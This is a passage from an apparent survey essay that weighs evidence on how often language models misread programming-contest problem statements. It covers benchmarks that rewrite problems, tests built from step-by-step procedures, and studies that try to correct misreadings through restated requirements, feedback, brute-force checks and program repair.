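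Each rewrite had to pass several automatic checks. A trusted solver had to reproduce the example outputs in the new text, which verifies the examples but not the prose. A model from outside the panel had to solve the problem from the rewritten statement and pass a basic set of tests, which is better evidence that the task could still be worked out from the text. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had to give the rewrite full marks for faithfulness to the original.

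Three undergraduates with modest Codeforces ratings then compared 480 rewrites with their originals. They judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful by majority vote. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20 but did not have the other 1,650 or so rewrites checked by hand. At the same rate, about 70 of these would also be unfaithful.

If the defects are spread evenly, they can explain only a few points of the fall. But the comparison uses only the last rewrite in each chain, and because the rewriting stops when models fail, it may tend to stop at defective statements. The results of the human check are not broken down by round, so they can't rule this out.

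Even a faithful rewrite can make a problem harder to solve without making it harder to read. If a statement no longer calls a network a tree, the solver has to notice that it is one before choosing the fast algorithm for trees. A model might read every rule correctly and miss this. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that models had relied on recognising textbook phrasing. That would also explain why the P problems lost more, because several of them have a standard fast algorithm that the usual wording brings to mind.

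### Tracing the failures to misreading

Sayeedi and colleagues give an example of a misread constraint, "exactly one" read as "at least one", but don't report how many such cases they found. They attribute 27.1% of crashes to misread input formats, which is 46 of the 170 crashes in a sample from the NP-complete problems. They count each failed test run as a crash, so a single program that misreads the first line of input can crash on every test and be counted many times.

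Two printed programs, one by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and one by Gemma 3 27B, look at first like clear cases of a model replacing the yes-or-no problem it was given with a familiar optimisation problem. The task is to decide whether certain points of a network can be connected within a budget. The first line of input has four numbers, the last of which is the budget, and the expected answer is "YES", meaning that such a connection exists. Both programs read only three numbers and are written to print the lowest cost.

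But according to the general description of this problem family, the grader compares a program's output with the lowest cost. Sayeedi and colleagues also explain that the budget in Gemma's statement appeared in the prose, not as a labelled input field. They print the two programs but not the statements. If the input section omitted the budget, or the required output was still a cost, the models may have read the statements correctly.

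Two scheduling programs by Mistral Medium 3.5 give better evidence. Both were written for rewrites of the same problem, in which each job is a series of operations that must run in order on different machines, and the program has to find the shortest total time. For one rewrite, the test had a single job of ten one-minute operations, five on each of two machines. The operations must run one after another, so the answer is 10. The program printed 5, the total work on each machine. Its method would be right if a job's operations could run at the same time, so it solves a version of the problem without the rule that they run in order.

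For the other rewrite, the model's program kept each job's operations in order but scheduled the jobs one by one in input order. It printed 40 when the best schedule took 20. Sayeedi and colleagues describe this as a misreading too, but the program follows all the rules and finds a poor schedule, so it is better classed as an algorithm error. The contrast suggests that Mistral Medium 3.5 could handle the ordering rule but missed it when the wording changed. With only one program per statement, though, chance could also explain the difference.

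### Changed rules in UniCode

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniCode*, combined the two designs. They used OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, to create variants of existing contest problems in five ways:

- retell the problem or add irrelevant detail
- change a rule
- raise the limits so that the problem needs a faster algorithm
- chain several algorithmic steps together
- merge two problems into one

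A rule change can be very small. The longest increasing subsequence of 1, 1, 2 has length 2, or 3 if the problem allows equal numbers. The method is nearly the same, so a model that solves the old version and fails the new one may well have overlooked the change. The last three kinds of variant are designed to require more reasoning, so a lower solve rate on them is weak evidence of misreading.

Solve rates fell by an average of 31.2% from the original problems to the variants. Some models held up well when only the story changed. Rule changes consistently lowered solve rates, but the worst results came from variants that chained steps or merged problems. o4-mini's largest drop, 37%, came when the limits were raised. Harder reasoning could explain this pattern at least as well as poor reading.

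Memorization may also explain part of the drop in scores. For their detailed comparison, Zheng and colleagues chose original problems published between May 2023 and March 2024, on which models had already done well. Models may have seen solutions to these problems in training. Even if they had not, some drop on the new problems would be likely, because the originals were chosen from those with high scores.

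Some of the variants are also defective. Experts reviewed 113 of them and found two invalid (1.8%). Among 115 problems that every model had failed, however, Zheng and colleagues found nine invalid ones (7.8%) and removed them. The generated tests also introduce errors. On 80 existing problems, test suites made the same way accepted only 94.5% of correct programs, so about one correct program in 18 would count as a failure.

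No human had written solutions for the new variants, so Zheng and colleagues had language models write brute-force solvers and used these to filter faster ones. The filter cut the rate at which several solvers shared a flaw from 18.7% to 5.2%. The filter would not help if the brute-force solver missed the same changed rule as the faster ones, because the expected outputs would follow the misreading and a correct program would fail.

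### What "modeling error" means

Zheng and colleagues also had a language model label the errors in failed programs, using passing solutions and failed tests for comparison. They charted the share of each error type for each model and identified modeling errors and complexity errors (algorithms that are too slow) as the main types.

The share of modeling errors doesn't measure how often models misread problems. The main text defines a modeling error as choosing the wrong kind of algorithm. The labelling prompt adds that the choice is "due to misinterpreting the problem variant", which makes misreading part of the label. There is no separate label for a model that understood the variant but picked a method that doesn't work. A tulip program that omits k and one that always waters the fullest bed could both count as modeling errors, although only the first involves a misreading.

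### The pull of familiar problems

Zheng and colleagues argue that models often fall back on the logic of the original problem, and call this "seed-problem regression". One of their two examples merges a problem about palindromes with one about alternating odd and even numbers. The solver must remove exactly k numbers so that the rest can form a palindrome in which odd and even numbers alternate. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote programs that only balanced the counts of odd and even numbers. Given the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and k = 1, that approach would keep 1, 2, 3, which alternate but cannot form a palindrome.

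These programs leave out a stated rule, so they could well be misreadings. But they solve a reduced version of the new problem rather than either of the original problems. One original problem asked whether a string could become a palindrome after some letters were removed, and the other asked for an alternating stretch of a list.

In the other example, the original problem was to find the subset with the largest product, given at most 13 numbers. The variant allows 200 numbers and requires choosing exactly K of them. Models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote programs that try every combination, which is infeasible at that size. The programs do choose exactly K numbers, so the models picked up the new rule, but they may have missed the new limit or found no faster method.

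Zheng and colleagues report only examples of regression to the original problem. The case would be stronger if every rejected program were tested against a solver for the original problem and the matches counted. The same test would suit the paired problems of Sayeedi and colleagues. Models did worse on the NP-complete version in 137 of 144 combinations of model and problem family, but those versions are harder anyway. It would be more useful to count how many programs written for the NP-complete version correctly solve the easier one.

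*The Imitation Game* (2026) looked for familiar habits in how models reason. On Codeforces problems rated below 1200, a model tried to write or reconstruct code during its reasoning in at least 20% of cases under two presentation formats, and in less than 1% under two reformulated ones. The study attributes the coding to memorised contest patterns, which it found more often on harder problems. But a statement that looks like a programming task may lead a model to write code whether or not it remembers a similar problem.

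Li and Mooney's *AlgoSimBench* tested more directly whether similar wording misleads models. Each of its 402 multiple-choice questions presents a problem and four others, one of which needs a similar algorithm. That option is worded very differently from the given problem, while the three wrong ones are worded similarly but need other methods. Search tools that compare the texts chose correctly only 7% to 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, as would be expected if they favor similar wording.

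Among the language models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.9%, GPT-4o 41.5% and o3-mini 65.9%. None fell far below chance as the search tools did, so wording did not dominate their choices, though it may have contributed to their errors. When a model first summarised the problems without their stories, the average barely changed, from 45.1% to 44.2%. It rose to 54.8% when the models compared attempted solutions in plain language, which suggests that they had more trouble working out the algorithms than ignoring the stories.

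## Tests that supply the procedure and ask only that it be followed

Rewriting a contest problem can make it harder to solve as well as harder to read. Another kind of test gives the model a complete procedure in words and some input data, and asks it to follow the steps and report the result. The model doesn't have to devise an algorithm, so if the procedure is sound, a wrong result must come from misreading a step or making a mistake in carrying one out.

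### Turning contest solutions into instructions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Logical Instruction Generation*, built a test of this kind, called LogicIFEval, from solutions to difficult simulation problems, in which a program has to imitate a process step by step. The problems came from Codeforces, where they were rated above 1700, and from POJ, Peking University's online judge. OpenAI's o4-mini converted each solution as follows:

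1. It replaced the names of functions and variables with neutral ones such as "A" and "val", which gave no hint of what the program was for.
2. It added one to three counters that record what happens inside the program, such as how many times a loop runs.
3. It made the program's logic more complicated while keeping the main result the same.
4. It described the program in conversational language, as if talking someone through the work by phone. It then checked the description against the code, with up to three rounds of corrections.

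Zhang and colleagues ran the finished programs to get the correct outputs and counter values. They kept 426 of the 1,107 programs, with 3,050 test cases. They removed near-duplicates. They also removed test cases in which a counter reached 50, so that models would not fail just because a loop was very long. The instructions average 662 words.

One test tells the model to sort a list from largest to smallest and take the numbers in turn. The model adds each number to a bag and to a running total, then records the bag's size if it is a new maximum. If the total is below zero, the model then removes the smallest number from both. For the list 3, −1, −5, the bag ends with two numbers after one removal, and its largest size was three. A model that measured the bag after the removal would report a largest size of two, though its main output, the final number of items, would still be right.

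The models had to do all this in text, without writing code or using tools. An instruction had about seven test cases on average, and it counted as followed only if the model got every output and every counter right in all of them.

Five computer scientists, all co-authors, checked a random sample of 136 instructions line by line against the code, with two people reading each one. They judged 97% of the sample to be complete and correct. At that rate, about 13 of the 426 instructions would be faulty.

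### Results for models from 2024 and 2025

GPT-5, released in August 2025, did best of the 21 configurations, following 84.98% of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, followed 69.72% with thinking enabled and 43.90% without it. GPT-4o, from 2024, followed 20.66%.

This scoring is much stricter than that of a contest judge, which would check only the outputs. GPT-5 failed 64 instructions, but on 36 of them it got every output right and only a counter wrong. The same was true of 75 of the 129 instructions that Claude Sonnet 4 failed with thinking enabled. If every model failed the 13 or so faulty instructions, those would account for about a fifth of GPT-5's failures.

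### Five types of error

Zhang and colleagues read through some of the failures and defined five types:

- **Control flow misexecution:** the model runs a loop, branch or function call incorrectly.
- **State tracking error:** it fails to keep a counter, list or other stored value up to date.
- **Missing logic elements:** it leaves out a required part, such as a loop or the handling of a special case.
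- **Misordered execution:** it performs steps in the wrong order.
- **Instruction misinterpretation:** "misunderstanding the instruction's intent, leading to hallucinated steps, misapplied patterns, or ignored constraints".

The last type is the closest to misreading. They then used GPT-4.1 to help sort the failures of eight model configurations into these types. For five of the eight, the published shares exactly fit the number of instructions failed, with one label for each, so it is possible to work out how many got the misinterpretation label:

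| Model | Failed instructions | Share labelled misinterpretation | Reconstructed count | Share of all 426 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 29.7% | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 185 | 27.6% | 51 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 283 | 22.6% | 64 | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 129 | 20.9% | 27 | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without thinking | 239 | 19.2% | 46 | 10.8% |

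The misinterpretation share was 17.5% for Qwen3-32B, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.6% for Gemma 3 27B. All eight configurations use models from 2025.

Of the models in the table, GPT-5 has the highest share of misinterpretations among its failures but the fewest misinterpretations per instruction, because it makes few errors of any kind. Thinking has a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 4. It reduced misinterpretations from 46 to 27, but their share of failures rose slightly because control flow errors fell proportionally more, from 97 to 38.

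### What the labelled examples show

Zhang and colleagues print one full example of each type. The misinterpretation example comes from a program that finds the most ones a row of ones and zeros can have after one unbroken stretch is flipped. The instruction doesn't mention flipping. It describes a process g that splits the row in half and calls itself on each half with "depth plus 1", and the task is to find the greatest depth reached.

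For the row 1, 0, 1, 0, the process starts at depth 1, so both halves should be at depth 2 and the single digits at depth 3. The model put the left half at depth 2 and the right half at depth 3. It also placed the right part one level deeper than the left at the next two splits, and reported a greatest depth of 5. It still got the correct output, 3, and the correct number of calls, 7.

This looks like a misreading, because all four wrong depths follow from one mistaken rule: that "depth plus 1" permanently raises the depth, so the second call starts from the raised value. A test with eight digits could check this, since the model should then report a depth of 7 instead of the correct 4.

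In the example of control flow misexecution, by contrast, the error was almost certainly a slip, because the model had already applied the rule correctly. The procedure looks up a number's parent and must call itself again whenever the parent is a different number. The model followed this rule for the number 1 early in its answer, but when 1 came up again, it read off the parent and skipped the extra call, so it counted 12 calls instead of 13.

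Two of the other examples might be better labelled as misreadings, or blamed on the instructions. In one, the model had to record the largest size of a collection, checking right after it removed an item. The model also checked after adding items, and reported 3 when the program gave 2. Zhang and colleagues call this a state tracking error. But the instruction also gives a conflicting definition at the end, where it describes the counter as the largest number of items "that ever sat in heap at once", which was 3.

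In the other, the instruction introduces a loop that "keeps going until x becomes zero". The numbered steps then say to process an item before checking for zero, so the item at position zero should be included. The model stopped as soon as x reached zero and missed that item. The error is labelled misordered execution, but the model may have been following the introductory sentence. The numbered steps do specify the correct order, so this instruction is less clearly at fault than the one about the collection.

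Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their error types overlap, and the model judge can mislabel errors, so the misinterpretation counts could easily be too high or too low.

### How often models slip on steps they understand

Two other tests use procedures so simple that there is little to misread. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without thinking, was nearly always right on the first turn, so it had understood the task. But in more than half of its runs, it made a mistake within 15 turns.

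A model that rarely makes mistakes can still fail a long procedure. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, the chance of a perfect run drops below one half at 69 steps. A LogicIFEval instruction has about seven test cases, and the model must get all of them right to pass, so a single error among perhaps hundreds of steps can make it fail.

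When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the earlier turns of a conversation, models without thinking made more mistakes later, but Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not. The first result slightly weakens the case for a misreading in the depth example, because the model may have made a mistake at the first split and then copied its own pattern.

The strongest models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single answer and be right at least 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-5's failures on LogicIFEval, where no counter reaches 50. But keeping a running total is much easier than following nested calls, each with its own stored values.

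*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) measured that difficulty separately. Its procedures start from two numbers, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. Across 15 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one. Many failed answers stopped before the end of the procedure or gave no final result.

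So a wrong counter on LogicIFEval is weak evidence of misreading. Seeing how a model's failures are spread over the test cases for one instruction would help separate misreading from slips. A misread rule should cause an error in every case where the rule makes a difference, while slips should be scattered and often disappear when the model tries again. Zhang and colleagues report one label per failed instruction, which does not show how the failures are spread.

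### What applies to contest problems

A contest statement describes a goal, and the solver has to find the steps. For the flipping program, the goal would be to find the largest number of ones a row can have after flipping one unbroken stretch. A solver who overlooked "unbroken" would answer 4 for the row 1, 0, 1, 0 instead of 3. No model could make that mistake on LogicIFEval, because its instruction for this program includes neither the goal nor the word "unbroken". The neutral names also make the task harder to mistake for a familiar problem, one of the suspected causes of misreading in contests.

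On the other hand, many failures on LogicIFEval would not occur in a contest, because a model that writes a program leaves the loops and the counting to the computer. Control flow and state tracking errors account for 35 of GPT-5's 64 failures, and most of these errors probably have no equivalent in a contest submission. For these reasons, the 4.5% in the table is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 misreads a contest problem.

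The evidence that a model can get an explicit rule wrong and still produce the right output, as in the depth example, does carry over. The counters are useful for the same reason. An investigator could ask a model to work through a small tulip problem by hand and report how many beds it watered as well as how many tulips. With the counts 5, 1, 1, 5 and k = 1, a model that missed the limit would report two beds, which would show which rule it had missed.

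### Training a model to follow instructions

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from 2025, on a separate set of generated instructions called LogicIFTrain. The model's score rose by 16.7 percentage points on a smaller, 102-instruction version of the benchmark. If the score counts whole instructions, the gain is 17 instructions.

This gain does not show that the model became better at reading, because it could also have come from writing out steps more carefully or losing track of fewer values. Zhang and colleagues do not break down the model's errors by type after the training. Better execution seems more likely, since small models often fail at steps that need no interpretation. Testing the model on the arithmetic procedures of Panda and colleagues before and after the training would help distinguish the two explanations. A similar gain there would point to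 better execution. If the model improved only on LogicIFEval, better reading would be more plausible, though the model might also have become used to the way o4-mini phrases instructions.

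## Attempts to catch or correct a misreading

Another way to measure how much misreading affects a model's performance is to try to correct it and see whether the model solves more problems. Researchers have had models explain a problem before coding, given them feedback, checked their work against the sample tests and repaired rejected programs. Most of these remedies change more than the reading, though, so a higher solve rate is hard to attribute to better reading alone.

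### What a fair test would look like

Suppose a model fails the tulip problem because it overlooks k. An experimenter could add a reminder to the prompt that the gardener has water for at most k beds, without hinting at the algorithm, and run the model again. If the new program passes, the reminder may have corrected the misreading. But models sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help, so the experimenter should also rerun the model without the reminder and compare the two solve rates.

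Even this test would miss some misreadings, because a model that understands the reminder may still not find the harder algorithm that the limit requires. The gain therefore reflects only the misreadings whose correction was enough for the model to solve the problem, and the true number of misreadings could be higher.

### Having the model explain the problem first

Hadhoud and colleagues tested 19 models from 2024 and 2025 under three conditions. Each model wrote programs from the problem statement alone, from the statement and an editorial it had written itself, and from the statement and the gold editorial. The model's own editorial had to restate the problem and describe a method. The table gives the average share of problems solved, based on one C++ program per problem in each condition.

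| Problems | Statement only | With the model's own editorial | With the gold editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 83 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Easiest 26 | 41.3% | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Middle 28 | 22.2% | 21.6% | 39.1% |
| Hardest 29 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |

Writing an editorial first made no difference on average, but some models' results changed greatly, in both directions. Eight models did better, ten did worse and one stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved 38 problems, up from 24 and two more than it solved with the gold editorial. GPT-OSS-120B solved 26, down from 34.

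This comparison doesn't isolate reading, because the editorial contains a plan as well as a restatement. A model might include k in its restatement of the tulip problem and then commit to always watering the fullest bed. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a faulty editorial can commit a model to a bad plan. Worse planning could therefore offset the benefit of better reading.

The editorial DeepSeek-R1 wrote gave it no outside information, so its gain must have come from writing more, rereading the statement, or chance. It may have misread some of the newly solved problems when it went straight to code. Comparing its failed direct programs with programs that solve plausible misreadings of those problems could show how many.

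The gold editorial raised the average by 14.5 percentage points, but as noted earlier, it both clarifies the rules and supplies the algorithm.

Hadhoud and colleagues also gave three open models editorials written by stronger models. Each did at least as well with another model's editorial as with its own, and often much better. A stronger model may be a better reader, but it is also a better planner, so this experiment has the same limitation. A simple variation would pass on only the restatement of the problem from each editorial, without the method. If the open models still improved, better reading would be the likely reason.

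### Feedback on the model's understanding

Yang and colleagues come closer to a fair test, because they measured the effect of feedback at each of their four stages: understanding, planning, coding and debugging. They tested 13 models released between November 2023 and November 2024 and gave feedback to all but OpenAI's o1-mini.

In the main experiment, o1-mini gave the feedback instead of a person. It played either a "student" programmer, using only its own knowledge, or a "teacher", who could also consult the dataset's notes on each problem, algorithm summaries and correct solutions. On problems published after the models' training data ended, student feedback raised the average solve rate from 23.3% to 26.4%, and teacher feedback raised it to 32.6%.

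Those gains cover all four stages together. Feedback on understanding helped least and feedback on coding helped most. Yang and colleagues plot the gain for each stage but don't state the figures in their discussion. If the four gains add up to the total, feedback on understanding accounts for at most a quarter of it, or about 0.8 percentage points with the student and 2.3 with the teacher. This limit doesn't hold if the effects of the stages overlap.

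Yang and colleagues conclude that models readily understand problem statements but struggle to write correct code. As further evidence, they report how accurately the models summarised each problem's requirements and how often they chose a suitable algorithm:

| Stage | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Planning | 72% | 53% | 41% |

The figures for understanding look high, but it isn't clear whether they are shares of problems or of individual requirements. Hard problems have about 12 notes each. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each note right, it would get all 12 right on only about 28% of hard problems.

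A small manual check favours the more optimistic interpretation. Two master's students graded each model's understanding of 20 problems, ten easy and ten of medium difficulty. Yang and colleagues report that models were right on every aspect of understanding for an average of 18.2 problems. If the percentages in the table were shares of individual notes, the expected average would be about 12. However, the students graded no hard problems, which have the most rules to misread.

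The automatic scores also depend heavily on one model. o1-mini drafted the notes, and people reviewed them only where three runs of o1-mini disagreed. o1-mini then compared the other models' summaries with those notes. If it misread a rule the same way in all three runs, the wrong note would have gone into the dataset unreviewed. A model that read the rule correctly could then lose marks, and the simulated teacher might steer it towards the wrong reading.

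Even accurate feedback at this stage can include more than the rules, such as the running time a solution needs. The small gain is therefore decent evidence that misreading was rarely the only thing still keeping these models from a correct solution, but weaker evidence about how often they misread.

Yang and colleagues ran two experiments with real people, but neither was about understanding the problem. In one, five graduate students pointed out errors in GPT-4 Turbo's programs for 300 problems, after o1-mini had given feedback. The solve rate rose from 38% to 62%. The students could consult the dataset, including correct solutions. None of the 11 types of bug that Yang and colleagues counted is misreading. The other experiment tested feedback during coding on 60 problems. GPT-4 Turbo solved 20 alone, 25 with simulated feedback and 29 when people added to that feedback.

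### Checking a brute-force solver against the samples

A system can also check for misreadings without outside help, by testing its understanding of the problem on the sample tests. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with one language model acting as four agents. A Planner restates the problem in formal terms and suggests an algorithm, a Solver writes the C++ program, an Oracle builds further tests, and a Hacker looks for inputs that break the program.

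One of the Solver's prompts tells the model to write two short Python programs, a brute-force solution and a generator of small random inputs. The system runs the brute-force solution on every sample test. If an output is wrong, the prompt says, "your understanding of the problem is wrong (or your brute force is buggy)", and the model has to revise the brute-force solution. Once it passes, the system compares its outputs with the C++ program's on the random inputs.

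The first step is well designed for catching misreadings. A brute-force solver is unlikely to use a wrong algorithm or contain a bug, so a wrong output on a sample is stronger evidence of a misreading than it would be from an ordinary program.

The check can work only if a sample exposes the misreading. The table applies the check to five possible misreadings from earlier sections, assuming that the model writes a correct brute-force solver for the substituted problem.

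| Misreading | What the brute-force solver does on the samples | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips: there is no limit k | Prints 10, the correct answer | No |
| Tulips: two dry beds must lie between watered ones | Prints 10, the correct answer | No |
| Tulips: the first and last beds are neighbours | Prints 6 instead of 10 | Yes |
| CCPC: copies may not share a letter | Prints 1, the correct answer | No |
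| *Arts and Computing Students*: students may move to any empty seat | Finds an arrangement in the second sample, where none exists | Yes |

Three of the five misreadings would pass the sample tests. These five are not representative, but they show that passing the sample tests is weak evidence of correct reading. Extra tests could help, such as one for the tulip problem with k = 1, but someone has to supply the right answers. If the model works them out, they will follow its own reading of the rules.

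### When the solver and the checker share a misreading

The second step, comparing two programs on random inputs, is good at finding bugs and bad algorithms. It can't detect a misreading that both programs share, because their outputs will match on every input. These matches may even make the mistake harder to find, because the program appears to have passed hundreds of tests.

The comparison can also do harm when only the brute-force solver is wrong. If the solver ignores k but the C++ program handles k correctly, a system that treats the solver's output as correct will reject the C++ program and may change it until it ignores k as well.

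Using two independent readers would reduce both risks. If each misreads one problem in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will misread only one in a hundred. Two programs by the same model are unlikely to have unrelated errors, so it would be better to have a different model write the brute-force solver from the original statement. Even then, both models could make the same mistake, because some sentences mislead nearly every reader.

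Solvita's Planner could make shared misreadings more likely. It removes the story and restates the problem as an objective, inputs, outputs, constraints and edge cases. This could help the other agents by making every rule explicit, but if the Planner leaves out k and the others work from its version, they will all solve the problem without k.

The prompt for repairing a failed program has a related weakness in that it doesn't list misreading as a possible cause. It tells the model to name the root cause and suggests overflow, an off-by-one error, a wrong formula, a missing edge case, a wrong data structure, excessive time or memory, or "other". The model could still notice a missed rule because the prompt includes the problem description, but the prompt directs attention to the code.

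### What Solvita's results show

Li and colleagues tested Solvita on several sets of problems. The table gives its solve rates with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on CodeContests, a set of 165 problems, and on 400 problems from *AetherCode*. Each agent has a memory of earlier problems, which is empty in the "untrained" version.

| Configuration | CodeContests | *AetherCode* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one answer | 40.0% | 18.0% |
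| Solvita, untrained | 67.7% | 35.0% |
| Solvita, trained | 82.4% | 49.3% |

Solvita's highest solve rate was 89.1%, on CodeContests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved 47.3% with one answer. This is the best contest result here for a system that reformulates the requirements before it writes code. It doesn't show how much the reformulation helped, because Solvita also plans, tests and repairs its programs, and the step from one answer to the untrained system adds all of these at once.

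Solvita's component ablation tests only the memories of the Solver, Hacker and Oracle, so it does not measure the separate effects of the Planner's rewriting or the brute-force check. A direct test would run Solvita on the same problems with and without the check. It would also record how often the first brute-force solver fails a sample, and whether the model then changes its reading of the problem or only fixes a bug.

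Li and colleagues break down the remaining errors by type. Solvita made fewer errors in every category than GPT-5.4 did with single answers, including in "Edge/Spec". That category combines missed edge cases with mismatches between the program and the specification, so misreadings may or may not have decreased.

A separate experiment measured how well the Oracle and Hacker judge programs known to be right or wrong. With GPT-5.4, the two agents together detected 90.6% of the wrong programs and accepted 95.4% of the correct ones. Shared misreadings could explain some of the wrong programs they missed, and a misreading by the Oracle could explain some of the correct ones it rejected. Sorting those errors by cause would show whether the tests have the blind spot described above.

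### Repairing rejected programs

Repair starts after the judge has rejected a program. The verdict shows that something is wrong, but not that the model needs to reread the statement. Judging by the agent logs of Dong and Shigida, a model can keep submitting variations of a program based on the same misunderstanding.

Wei and colleagues used the error labels described earlier to guide repairs to DeepSeek-R1's 75 failed programs. They diagnosed each program using both manual and automated analysis, then gave the model a series of prompts chosen from seven strategies, such as fixing the syntax, completing the logic or replacing the whole algorithm. If the program still failed, they had the model start again from a longer, structured prompt.

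| Difficulty | Solved at first | After the dialogue | After starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up (13 problems) | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Bronze (36) | 0 | 17 | 27 |
| Silver (31) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| All (80) | 5 | 29 | 46 |

(The paper's breakdown by type of problem gives 30 solved after the dialogue, so one of its middle figures must be wrong. Both breakdowns end at 46.)

One of the seven strategies targets misreading by clarifying ambiguous descriptions or constraints so that the model's understanding matches the problem's intent. Replacing the whole algorithm could also help, since Wei and colleagues use that strategy when the original approach doesn't fit the requirements. But they don't break down their results by strategy or type of error, so how many solutions came from clarification is unknown.

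The totals don't show how many misreadings the repairs corrected. According to the labels, at most 17 programs were based on a misreading of the requirements. The repairs fixed 41 programs and left 34 unsolved, so the fixed programs could include all 17 or none of them. Wei and colleagues describe two repairs in detail and present neither as correcting a misreading. One fixed a faulty condition and then a problem with numerical precision. The other succeeded after the model received the structured prompt, but they don't say what had been wrong.

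That structured prompt includes a model of the problem, the algorithm's aims, solution ideas, implementation details and constraints. Like a gold editorial, it corrects the reading and also supplies much of the solution, so the 17 problems solved at this stage could have needed either kind of help.

DeepSeek-R1 also had more attempts during repair than it had at first, when it wrote one program per problem with a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run. Wei and colleagues did not report how many problems it would have solved with the same number of fresh attempts and no diagnosis. Its starting score was oddly low, so that number could be well above five.
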